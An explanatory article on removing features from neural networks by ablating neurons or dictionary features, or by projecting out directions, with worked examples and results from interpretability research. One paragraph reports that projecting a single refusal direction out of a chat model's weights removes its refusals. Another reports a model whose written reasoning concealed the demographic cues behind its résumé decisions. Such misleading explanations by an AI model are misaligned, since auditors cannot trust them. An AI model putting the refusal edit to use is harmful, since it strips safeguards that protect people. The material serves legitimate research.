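# Removing features from neural networks by ablating neurons or projecting out subspaces

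## Features, and what removing one means

A trained neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers that carry information about the input, such as which language a text is in or whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Researchers call a property represented this way a feature or a concept. Removing a feature means editing these numbers, or the weights that produce them, so that the property is no longer represented or no longer affects the output. Developers do this to correct a model's behaviour, while auditors and scientists more often do it to learn what the behaviour depended on.

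The methods fall into two families. Unit ablation sets chosen neurons, or other single units, to zero or another constant. Subspace projection subtracts the part of the network's internal vectors that lies along one or more chosen directions.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the transformer computes for one token at one layer.

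*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that work on feature removal now mostly takes for granted. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Information in the stream persists until a later block cancels it, and if someone removes information, a later block can add it again.

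Neurons sit inside the MLP block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and editing the parts of language models, define a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The block takes the dot product of the first vector with the residual stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which yields a single number, the neuron's own activation. The second is the write vector, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by that number. For one neuron:

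> residual stream *x* → dot product with input weights *k* → nonlinear function → activation *s* (one number) → *s* times write vector *v* → added back to the residual stream

The block's output is the sum *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … over all its neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Setting *s*₁ to zero removes the first term and leaves the others unchanged.

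There is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons inside the MLP block can't be rotated this way because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so they are at least candidates for having one meaning each.

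### Features as directions, and superposition

Many neurons fail that test, and a direction in activation space is a more promising unit. In a well-known example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea. As *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it, each feature has a fixed direction, and an activation that contains several features is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. If this holds for gender, and *v* is the gender direction scaled to length one, the dot product *h*·*v* measures how far an activation *h* lies along *v*.

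The idea that features are directions remains a hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. The strong form looks doubtful because researchers have found features that occupy several dimensions or lie along curves. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that a linear readout may work for such a feature even where changing the feature takes a nonlinear edit. Finding a direction that reads out a feature therefore doesn't guarantee that projecting out that direction will remove the feature.

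Networks also appear to represent more features than they have neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features share dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap causes little error because two rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out slight interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number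 of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. The scheme works as long as no colour mixes all three. Otherwise, different colours, such as a dark red and a salmon pink, get the same vector.

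In the same example, superposition means that removing red also affects other colors. Deleting the first coordinate removes red, but it also shortens green and blue from length 1 to about 0.87 each and completely removes cyan, the equal mixture of green and blue at (−1, 0). Here, switching off a dimension is the same operation as projecting out the red direction, so both families of methods have this problem. Researchers try to undo superposition by training sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into many separate directions.

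### Encoded, used or expressed

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen résumés, and someone asks for the applicant's gender to be removed from the model. The request is ambiguous because gender can be present in the model in three senses.

Gender is *encoded* if a classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the activations. Researchers train a small model to predict gender from the activation vector *h*, using applicants whose gender they know, and test it on held-out applicants. A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where the weights *w* and constant *b* are learned, and the sign of the result gives the predicted gender.

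In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used a nonlinear classifier to identify gender from embeddings of 24,000 synthetic CVs, testing nine text-embedding models. The classifier, which also received a few structured fields such as education, was correct in 97 to 99.5% of cases. The vectors still carried information about gender after names, pronouns and titles were removed from the biographies, since the classifier was correct in 74.5 to 80% of cases on data with equal numbers of men and women.

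But a high probe score can mislead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may rely on particular words instead, and a gender probe could rely on occupation in the same way. Probes can also memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check for this, which is to give word types random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as well. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models represent the direction of cause and effect, sets a stricter standard for the word "encode". The readout must reverse when a minimal change to an example reverses the right answer, and readouts along random directions must do no better than chance.

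A model *uses* gender if changing the gender and nothing else changes its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this by varying the demographic signals in otherwise identical résumés. With short, artificial prompts, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove the differences between groups. When they kept the instruction but added realistic detail, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants.

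Gender is *expressed* if it appears in the output itself, for instance in a written justification that mentions it. (Fel and colleagues also use "expression" for a concept's presence in activations, but the narrower sense keeps expression distinct from encoding.) In the résumé tests, Karvonen and Marks picked out 63 résumés on which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the demographic signal. The model's written reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender for any of them, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have judged the screener fair.

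How accurately a probe can decode information from a layer does not reliably show whether the network uses that information there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects. In the final layers, a probe on the activations of image patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same probe did poorly, but replacing the activations changed the answer.

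In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap inside a single probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into dictionary features, each a learned direction with its own activation. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true/false answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of answers. Ablating an equally large set of features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating a random set flipped 1%. Part of this difference is expected, because the features on both lists were selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to them, and the result covers only one probe on one model. The 6% is better evidence that a probe's largest weights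 are a poor guide to what the model uses.

An instruction to "remove gender" must therefore specify what to remove. The most demanding goal is to erase the encoded information, which is the aim of methods such as LEACE, a formula for deleting everything that a linear probe could read. Fel and colleagues propose limiting reliance instead, so the screener may still represent gender as long as its score does not change with it. Karvonen and Marks also targeted the decisions and accepted that the model might keep its general associations with gender. Filtering the written justifications would change only what the screener expresses, and its decisions would still be biased.

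### Temporary edits, permanent edits and steering

A researcher can remove a feature by changing either the activations or the weights. To change the activations, the researcher zeroes a neuron or subtracts a component of the activation vector during the forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output. The remaining layers then process the altered vector. The weights stay the same, so the researcher can restore the original model by dropping the intervention, and can easily run the same résumés with and without it.

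The second case changes the weights. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a developer selects a subset of the weights, trains it on examples of the wanted behaviour, and freezes the rest. The edit is saved in the model file, so nobody has to remember to switch it on. The two cases can overlap. Overwriting a neuron's write vector with zeros has exactly the same effect as zeroing its activation on every pass, and anyone who kept the old vector can put it back. An edit made by training has no such simple inverse, unless someone saved a copy of the original weights.

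Steering by adding a vector also uses a feature's direction, but it shifts the feature's value instead of removing the feature. It replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* is a strength the researcher picks, so every input shifts by the same amount. Projection subtracts (*h*·*v*)*v*, which depends on the input. Suppose two applicants' activations measure 3 and −1 along the gender direction. Steering with *α* = −2 moves them to 1 and −3. They are still 4 apart, so a probe with an adjusted threshold separates them as well as before. Projection moves both to 0, so the gender direction no longer distinguishes them.

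Karvonen and Marks instead set every applicant's component to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 and −1, for example, the component would become 1. They preferred this to setting the component to zero, which erases the difference just as thoroughly but had left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer.

Suppose an engineer projects a gender direction out of the screener, and men and women then get interviews at the same rate. Equal rates don't show whether the edit removed gender from the activations entirely or only along the direction the engineer measured. They also don't show whether the model had been using that direction or the edit disrupted the scores in some other way. The edit may have changed other features too, since the gender direction may overlap with those for occupation or parenthood. Gender could also come back if a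 later layer adds it again or further training moves it somewhere the edit doesn't reach.

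## Switching off individual neurons, dimensions and dictionary features

Unit ablation is the simpler family to describe. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the unit and the value that replaces its activation.

### What fixing one activation changes

In the notation introduced earlier, an MLP block's output is

> *m* = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*v*ₙ

Fixing the first activation at a constant *c* turns this into

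> *m*′ = *m* + (*c* − *s*₁)*v*₁

Setting *s*₁ to zero moves the residual stream only along *v*₁, by an amount that depends on the input. If *s*₁ is 4 on one token and 0 on the next, the edit subtracts 4*v*₁ from the first token's stream and leaves the second's unchanged. The other neurons in the block keep their activations, but the edit can change activations in later blocks.

We can calculate part of a neuron's effect on the model's answer from the weights. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token. Apart from a final normalization step, a neuron adds its activation *s* times the dot product of its write vector *v* with the token's vector to that token's score. A neuron whose write vector points towards the token "true" therefore pushes the answer that way whenever its activation is positive. Ahmad,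 Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, label neurons this way, but when they tested labelled neurons on true/false questions, some had no measurable effect and others worked against the model's verdict.

One can also ablate a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a block's output, but these coordinates are much worse units than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B's choice between a singular and a plural verb. The set was about 100 times larger when the units were coordinates of the MLP output than when they were neurons.

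### Choosing the units

The most direct way to find neurons that respond to a feature is to run two sets of text that differ in it, such as men's and women's résumés, through the network and rank the neurons by the difference in their average activation. This finds such neurons whether or not anything later in the network depends on them.

Attribution adds that second condition. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different right answers. "The keys on the table" requires "are", for example, and "the key on the table" requires "is". Each neuron gets the score

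> (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose one neuron's activation is 5 for "keys" and 1 for "key", with a gradient of 0.01, and another's is 2 and 1, with a gradient of 0.5. The first responds more strongly to the plural but scores only 0.04, against 0.5 for the second. The method is cheap, since one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all neurons at once.

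Attribution is an estimate that assumes the output changes linearly as the activation moves to its new value, so researchers normally ablate the top-scoring units to confirm the result. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this estimate on dictionary features. Across four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 91 to 97% of cases where ablation had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, which are based on how activations and outputs vary together, were right in 17 to 35% of those cases.

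In one example, Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a correlational method hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. This example was picked afterwards to illustrate that correlational rankings and ablation effects can disagree, but the overall figures support the same conclusion. One reason for the disagreement is that a probe may read only the last token, whereas an ablation also acts on earlier ones.

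Selecting features by correlation can work better when it also accounts for how active each feature is. In the true/false experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing 16 dictionary features from a probe. Ablating the features whose directions were closest to the probe's weights flipped 6.1% of answers, while ablating features chosen by a method that also used their activations flipped 17.6%.

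### What to put in place of the activation

Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and add their own, which is the last in this table.

| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The unit's average activation over a dataset |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input that lacks or reverses the relevant information |
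| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones |

The choice of replacement value matters because it can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later layers lose the information the unit carried about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. In spoofing, the new value carries false information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training.

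Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean can cause spoofing. If a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 7, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero removes that constant along with the small variation that carried information. If a neuron is at 10 on one token in ten and at 0 on the rest, setting it to its mean gives later layers a value of 1, which the neuron never normally has.

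Even a value that is ordinary for one unit can form an abnormal combination with the values of the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using activations that fill a disc of radius *r* in two dimensions. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from the centre. Such swaps eventually produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. This does no harm if later layers ignore the direction of the shift, but it can also activate normally inactive parts of the network, which may change the output for reasons unrelated to the unit's usual role.

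Li and Janson's optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's outputs as close as possible to the original model's on a chosen dataset. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, even a random one, because the expected loss of a random value is an average of the losses for individual constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them. Every method in this group deletes the same information, so any damage beyond the optimal constant's must come from spoofing.

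They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. By their argument, most of the damage that the older methods measure is spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the proportions could differ for single neurons.

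Counterfactual ablation also avoids unnatural values, by replacing a unit's value with the one it has on a similar input. But that value depends on the input chosen and may point to a specific wrong answer. Han and colleagues' study shows how much difference this makes. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution for each task, which was about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task. With counterfactual values, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

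They repeated the experiment with three kinds of replacement in one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell, the first number is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the fall on tasks in the other domains.

| Neurons selected for | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
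| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons affect their own domain more than the others whichever value replaces their activation, so the finding that they are specialized doesn't depend on the replacement value, though the size of the effect does. Counterfactual values lower accuracy within a domain by roughly three to eight times as much as the mean does. Han and colleagues expected this, because counterfactual values push the model towards the wrong answer, while the mean only withholds information. The neurons were also selected by an attribution score that approximates the effect of substituting counterfactual values, which favours those values. Replacing the activations of the physical-reasoning neurons with the mean lowers accuracy by only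 1.8 points, so someone who tried only the mean might conclude that these neurons hardly matter. Ahmad and colleagues treat every ablation as a dose of the removed signal, and replacing activations with zero or the mean sets that dose without calibrating it.

### Making the ablation permanent

Zeroing a neuron's write vector *v*₁, as described earlier, makes its zero ablation permanent. Zeroing the neuron's input weights usually has the same result, because the dot product is then always zero and the common nonlinear functions turn zero into zero. If the neuron has a bias term, however, its activation becomes a constant, and the neuron adds the same vector to every token. To make mean ablation permanent, a developer zeroes the write vector and adds the mean activation times the old *v*₁ to the block's output as a fixed bias.

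Researchers often ablate a unit only at the last token of a prompt, just before the answer, whereas a permanent edit to the weights applies to every token of every text. A developer who bases an edit on such an experiment should therefore test the edited model again.

The choice of which weights to zero also matters if the model will be trained further. If only the write vector is zeroed, the neuron still activates, and gradient descent can produce a new write vector. If the read weights, write vector and any bias are all zeroed, their gradients are zero too, because the write vector's gradient is multiplied by the activation, which is now zero, and the other gradients are multiplied by the write vector. That neuron stays off, although other neurons can still learn the same feature.

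### Dictionary features as units

A sparse autoencoder offers a different set of units for the same activations. In one common form, it computes an activation *f*ᵢ for each dictionary feature and uses these to write the network's activation *h* as a sum:

> *f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)
>
> *h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + constant + error

Like a neuron, each feature has weights *w*ᵢ for reading and a direction *d*ᵢ for writing. Ablating feature *i* replaces *h* with *h* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, this is the same as setting *f*ᵢ to zero and recomputing the sum.

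The error term must stay in the sum, as it does in Guo and colleagues' definition. Otherwise the network receives the autoencoder's copy of *h*, and the copying error adds to the effect of the ablation. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the copy had a normalized squared error of 0.21, while ablating the features that mattered most to the answer removed 5.7% of the activation's length. Using the copy would have changed the activation much more than the ablation did.

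Subtracting *f d* is not the same as projecting out *d*, which removes the activation's whole component along that direction. Suppose *d*₁ is (1, 0) and *d*₂ is (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains 2 units of the first feature and 5 of the second:

> *h* = 2*d*₁ + 5*d*₂ = (5, 4)
>
> ablating the first feature: *h* − 2*d*₁ = (3, 4)
>
> projecting out *d*₁: *h* − (*h*·*d*₁)*d*₁ = (0, 4)

Ablation leaves the second feature unchanged, since (3, 4) is 5*d*₂. Projection also deletes the part of the second feature that lies along *d*₁, so it turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) even on an input that contains only the second feature, where ablation changes nothing. If *h* has a large, nearly constant component along *d*, projection removes that as well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that the resulting damage can make a direction look informative when it carries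 almost no information about the input.

This precision depends on the autoencoder estimating *f* accurately. After the ablation, a linear readout along *d*₁ still gives 3, all of it from the second feature in this example. If the autoencoder had estimated *f*₁ as 1.6 instead of 2, the readout would give 3.4, because 0.4 of the first feature would remain. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the total size of their activations are known to make such underestimates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that refitting the activations of one such autoencoder raised them by 22.5% in a small synthetic model.

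Bal also found that ablating some dictionary features removes nothing, because they never become active when the feature they match is present. He matched each of the synthetic model's 22 known features to the nearest direction in the dictionary. The problem affected 2 of the 22 matches in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause was superposition, which had stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. A single dictionary direction can match both members of a pair, but because *f* can't be negative, it becomes active for only one of them. When Bal applied the test to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, 1 of the 7 features with a close match had the same problem.

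A dictionary's features may also capture only part of a concept. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests dictionary features as a way to erase topics from the embeddings of language models. In one autoencoder, it found three or four features each for Harry Potter and baseball, but subtracting them at any strength left the model's accuracy on those topics unchanged. The paper attributes this to the features missing some of what the embeddings hold about a topic. Sometimes the dictionary has no feature for a concept at all, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a problem for unlearning and for reducing bias. The features also depend on the training run. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired features with their counterparts from another run, for three dictionary settings in image models. Ablating one had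 nearly the same effect as ablating the other in only 12 to 70% of pairs.

### How few units a behaviour needs

Some behaviours depend on very few neurons. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form when every other neuron was fixed at its mean activation. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the true/false verdict in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

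Those studies began with a behaviour and looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started with the neurons instead. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the five neurons per layer with the highest attribution for each prompt, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. They tested these groups, which they call communities, on new prompts using zero ablation. Zeroing a community had to change the prediction substantially, and zeroing all the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are almost always important, had to leave it nearly unchanged.

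One community consists of six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how much the model's predictions changed on random prompts ending in "an". The median was 4.99 when they removed the six neurons. It was 0.053 when they kept those six and four of the almost-always-important neurons but removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Removing the six neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

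The six neurons partly duplicate one another. On prompts where the community was active, removing any one of them made almost no difference, even though the most important one could produce most of the community's effect by itself. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the community. Other communities have a single critical neuron. In a community of seven that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

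Behaviours like these account for a minority of what the model does. With communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled communities. They could explain the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3% of prompts. Most of the communities they classified complete common phrases or suppress particular words, and only 9% concern a topic. The true share could be higher, because the method uses only the last token and each run assigns a neuron to one community.

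Superposition is a likely reason broader concepts are harder to isolate. If a feature is spread over many neurons that also serve other features, ablating a few of them leaves most of the feature in place, while ablating all of them damages those other features. Han and colleagues found this trade-off in Qwen2.5-32B. When they ablated the top 0.05% of neurons for a task, accuracy fell by 15 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points elsewhere. When they ablated the top 5%, it fell by 43 points within the domain and 16.6 points elsewhere, so the larger ablation was much less selective.

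Dictionary features are meant to solve this problem but only partly do. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that different concepts produce overlapping ranges of activation in some dictionary features, as they do in some neurons. Switching off such a unit suppresses every concept that uses it. The paper proposes reducing an activation strongly only where its value clearly belongs to the target concept, and more gently where several concepts share the range. An auditor who wants to remove a model's awareness of being tested therefore can't assume that it is confined to a handful of neurons, as the rule for "an" is.

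## Projecting out a direction or a subspace

Subspace projection doesn't require a neuron or dictionary feature that matches the concept. The researcher needs only one or more directions in activation space.

### The projection formula

As with the gender direction earlier, projecting out one direction *v* of length one subtracts (*h*·*v*)*v* from an activation *h* and leaves a remainder at right angles to *v*. To project out several directions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, each of length one and at right angles to the others, one subtracts the component along each:

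> *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*₁)*u*₁ − … − (*h*·*u*ₖ)*u*ₖ

If these directions are the columns of a matrix *U*, then *U*ᵀ*h* is the list of the *k* dot products, and *UU*ᵀ*h* is the sum of the *k* components. The formula becomes

> *h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

Because the columns are orthonormal, *U*ᵀ*U* is the identity matrix, so *U*ᵀ*h*′ = *U*ᵀ*h* − *U*ᵀ*h* = 0. The vector *h*′ therefore has no component along any direction in the subspace, and it has the same component as *h* along every direction orthogonal to the subspace. It is the closest vector to *h* that has no component in the subspace.

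Subtracting the component along each direction separately works only if the directions are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap and together span the whole plane, so projecting out both should turn (5, 4) into (0, 0). Subtracting the two components separately instead gives (−3.72, −0.96), because it removes the shared part twice. Researchers therefore orthonormalize the directions first, which here means replacing (0.6, 0.8) with (0, 1). *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent hierarchies, does this with five directions from a probe for distance within a hierarchy and one from a probe for depth.

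### A worked example

Let *h* = (5, 10), and let the feature's direction be *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The feature's value is *h* · *v* = 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. The table compares projecting out *v* with zeroing dimension 2, where *v* has its larger weight.

| Edit | Activation | Feature along *v* | Orthogonal direction (−0.8, 0.6) | Feature on dimension 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 10) | 11 | 2 | 5 |
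| Project out *v* | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Zero dimension 2 | (5, 0) | 3 | −4 | 5 |

Projection removes the target completely and leaves the orthogonal direction at 2. Zeroing the dimension leaves 3 of the target's original 11 and moves the orthogonal direction from 2 to −4. But for a second feature that lies on dimension 1, zeroing leaves the value at 5, while projection moves it to −1.6. Neither edit disturbs other features less in general, because each preserves features orthogonal to what it removes.

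Zeroing dimensions removes less of the target feature in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions. If a feature's direction has equal weight on 4,000 dimensions, zeroing 40 of them removes 1% of the feature.

### Projecting the weights

The same edit can go into the weights. An MLP block's output is *Wa*, where *a* holds the neurons' activations and the columns of *W* are their write vectors. Suppose a developer replaces *W* with

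> *W*′ = *W* − *UU*ᵀ*W*

The block then outputs *W*′*a* = *Wa* − *UU*ᵀ(*Wa*), which is the old output with the subspace projected out. The same edit works for the output weights of an attention block. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all the blocks' outputs, so editing the embedding table and every weight matrix and bias that writes to the stream leaves it with no component in the subspace at any depth. Projecting the stream itself after the embedding and after every block has the same effect. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer* that the edited weights add no computation when the model runs. The two methods are not equivalent in a model that normalizes a block's output before adding it to the stream, unless the developer projects after the normalization.

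Projecting a direction out of the stream at one layer is a weaker edit, because later blocks can write the feature back. Editing one component is also weaker, because whatever the other components write along that direction stays. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that projecting a direction out of one attention head's output weights subtracts exactly one term from the stream, a fixed vector times a number that depends on the input.

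One well-known use of weight projection is to remove refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal, and that projecting it out of the weights does little damage to general abilities. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* extends the edit to sets of directions in each layer to erase knowledge of a topic.

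### Where the directions come from

The most common choice of direction for a yes/no feature is the difference of means, *δ*, the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) use the name "mean projection" for projecting out *δ*, which makes the two groups' averages identical. They also describe a version that uses a kind of multidimensional median, because a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its group. This median takes a lot of computation for long vectors, and they recommend the mean in practice.

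The difference of means also tolerates imperfect labels. A researcher's labels for "true statement" may contain human misconceptions, or the model may represent a related concept instead. The research group EleutherAI shows in a blog post that any linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant guess must have a positive dot product with *δ*. Moving an activation along *δ* therefore increases the output of every such readout, whichever one the model uses, and no other direction guarantees this.

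Another option is to project out the weights of a linear probe. This isn't equivalent, as one can see from four points that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) use for a different purpose in *LEACE*. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 regardless of the feature. The second is the first plus 1 if the feature is present, and the first minus 1 if it is absent.

| Activation | Feature | After projecting out *δ* | After projecting out the probe's weights |
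|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | no | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | yes | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | no | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so *δ* is (0, 2). Projecting it out leaves one "yes" and one "no" at each remaining point, so no classifier can tell the two classes apart. The best linear probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so its weights are proportional to (−1, 1). The first coordinate by itself holds no information about the feature, but the probe uses it to cancel irrelevant variation. Projecting out these weights defeats this probe, but a new one with a suitable threshold still gets three of the four points right.

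Haghighatkhah and colleagues identify a further problem with support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier. The classifier's weights depend mainly on the points near the boundary between the groups, so they may not reflect where most of each group lies.

Probe weights can also vary more from sample to sample than a difference of means. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent responses in language models, estimated a direction separately on two halves of a small dataset. The cosine similarity between the two estimates, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.29 for the weights of a regularized linear regression. Both methods separated test items about equally well, so the regression's two directions were rather different despite its good test accuracy.

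Principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, are a third source. An early method for word embeddings took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed the leading components of those differences. The result depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. Principal components of ordinary activations are a poor choice for removing a specific feature, since the largest variation may be unrelated to it. *H-Probes* uses them only as a comparison.

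### Iterative nullspace projection

If one probe's weights are not enough, a researcher can train another probe on what remains. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature.
2. Project its weights out of all the activations. This moves them into the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weights give zero.
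3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none does better than guessing the most common class.

Each new classifier's weights are at right angles to those of all the earlier classifiers, so the sequence of projections is equivalent to a single projection. For a yes/no feature, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on embeddings of the 150,000 most common words, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

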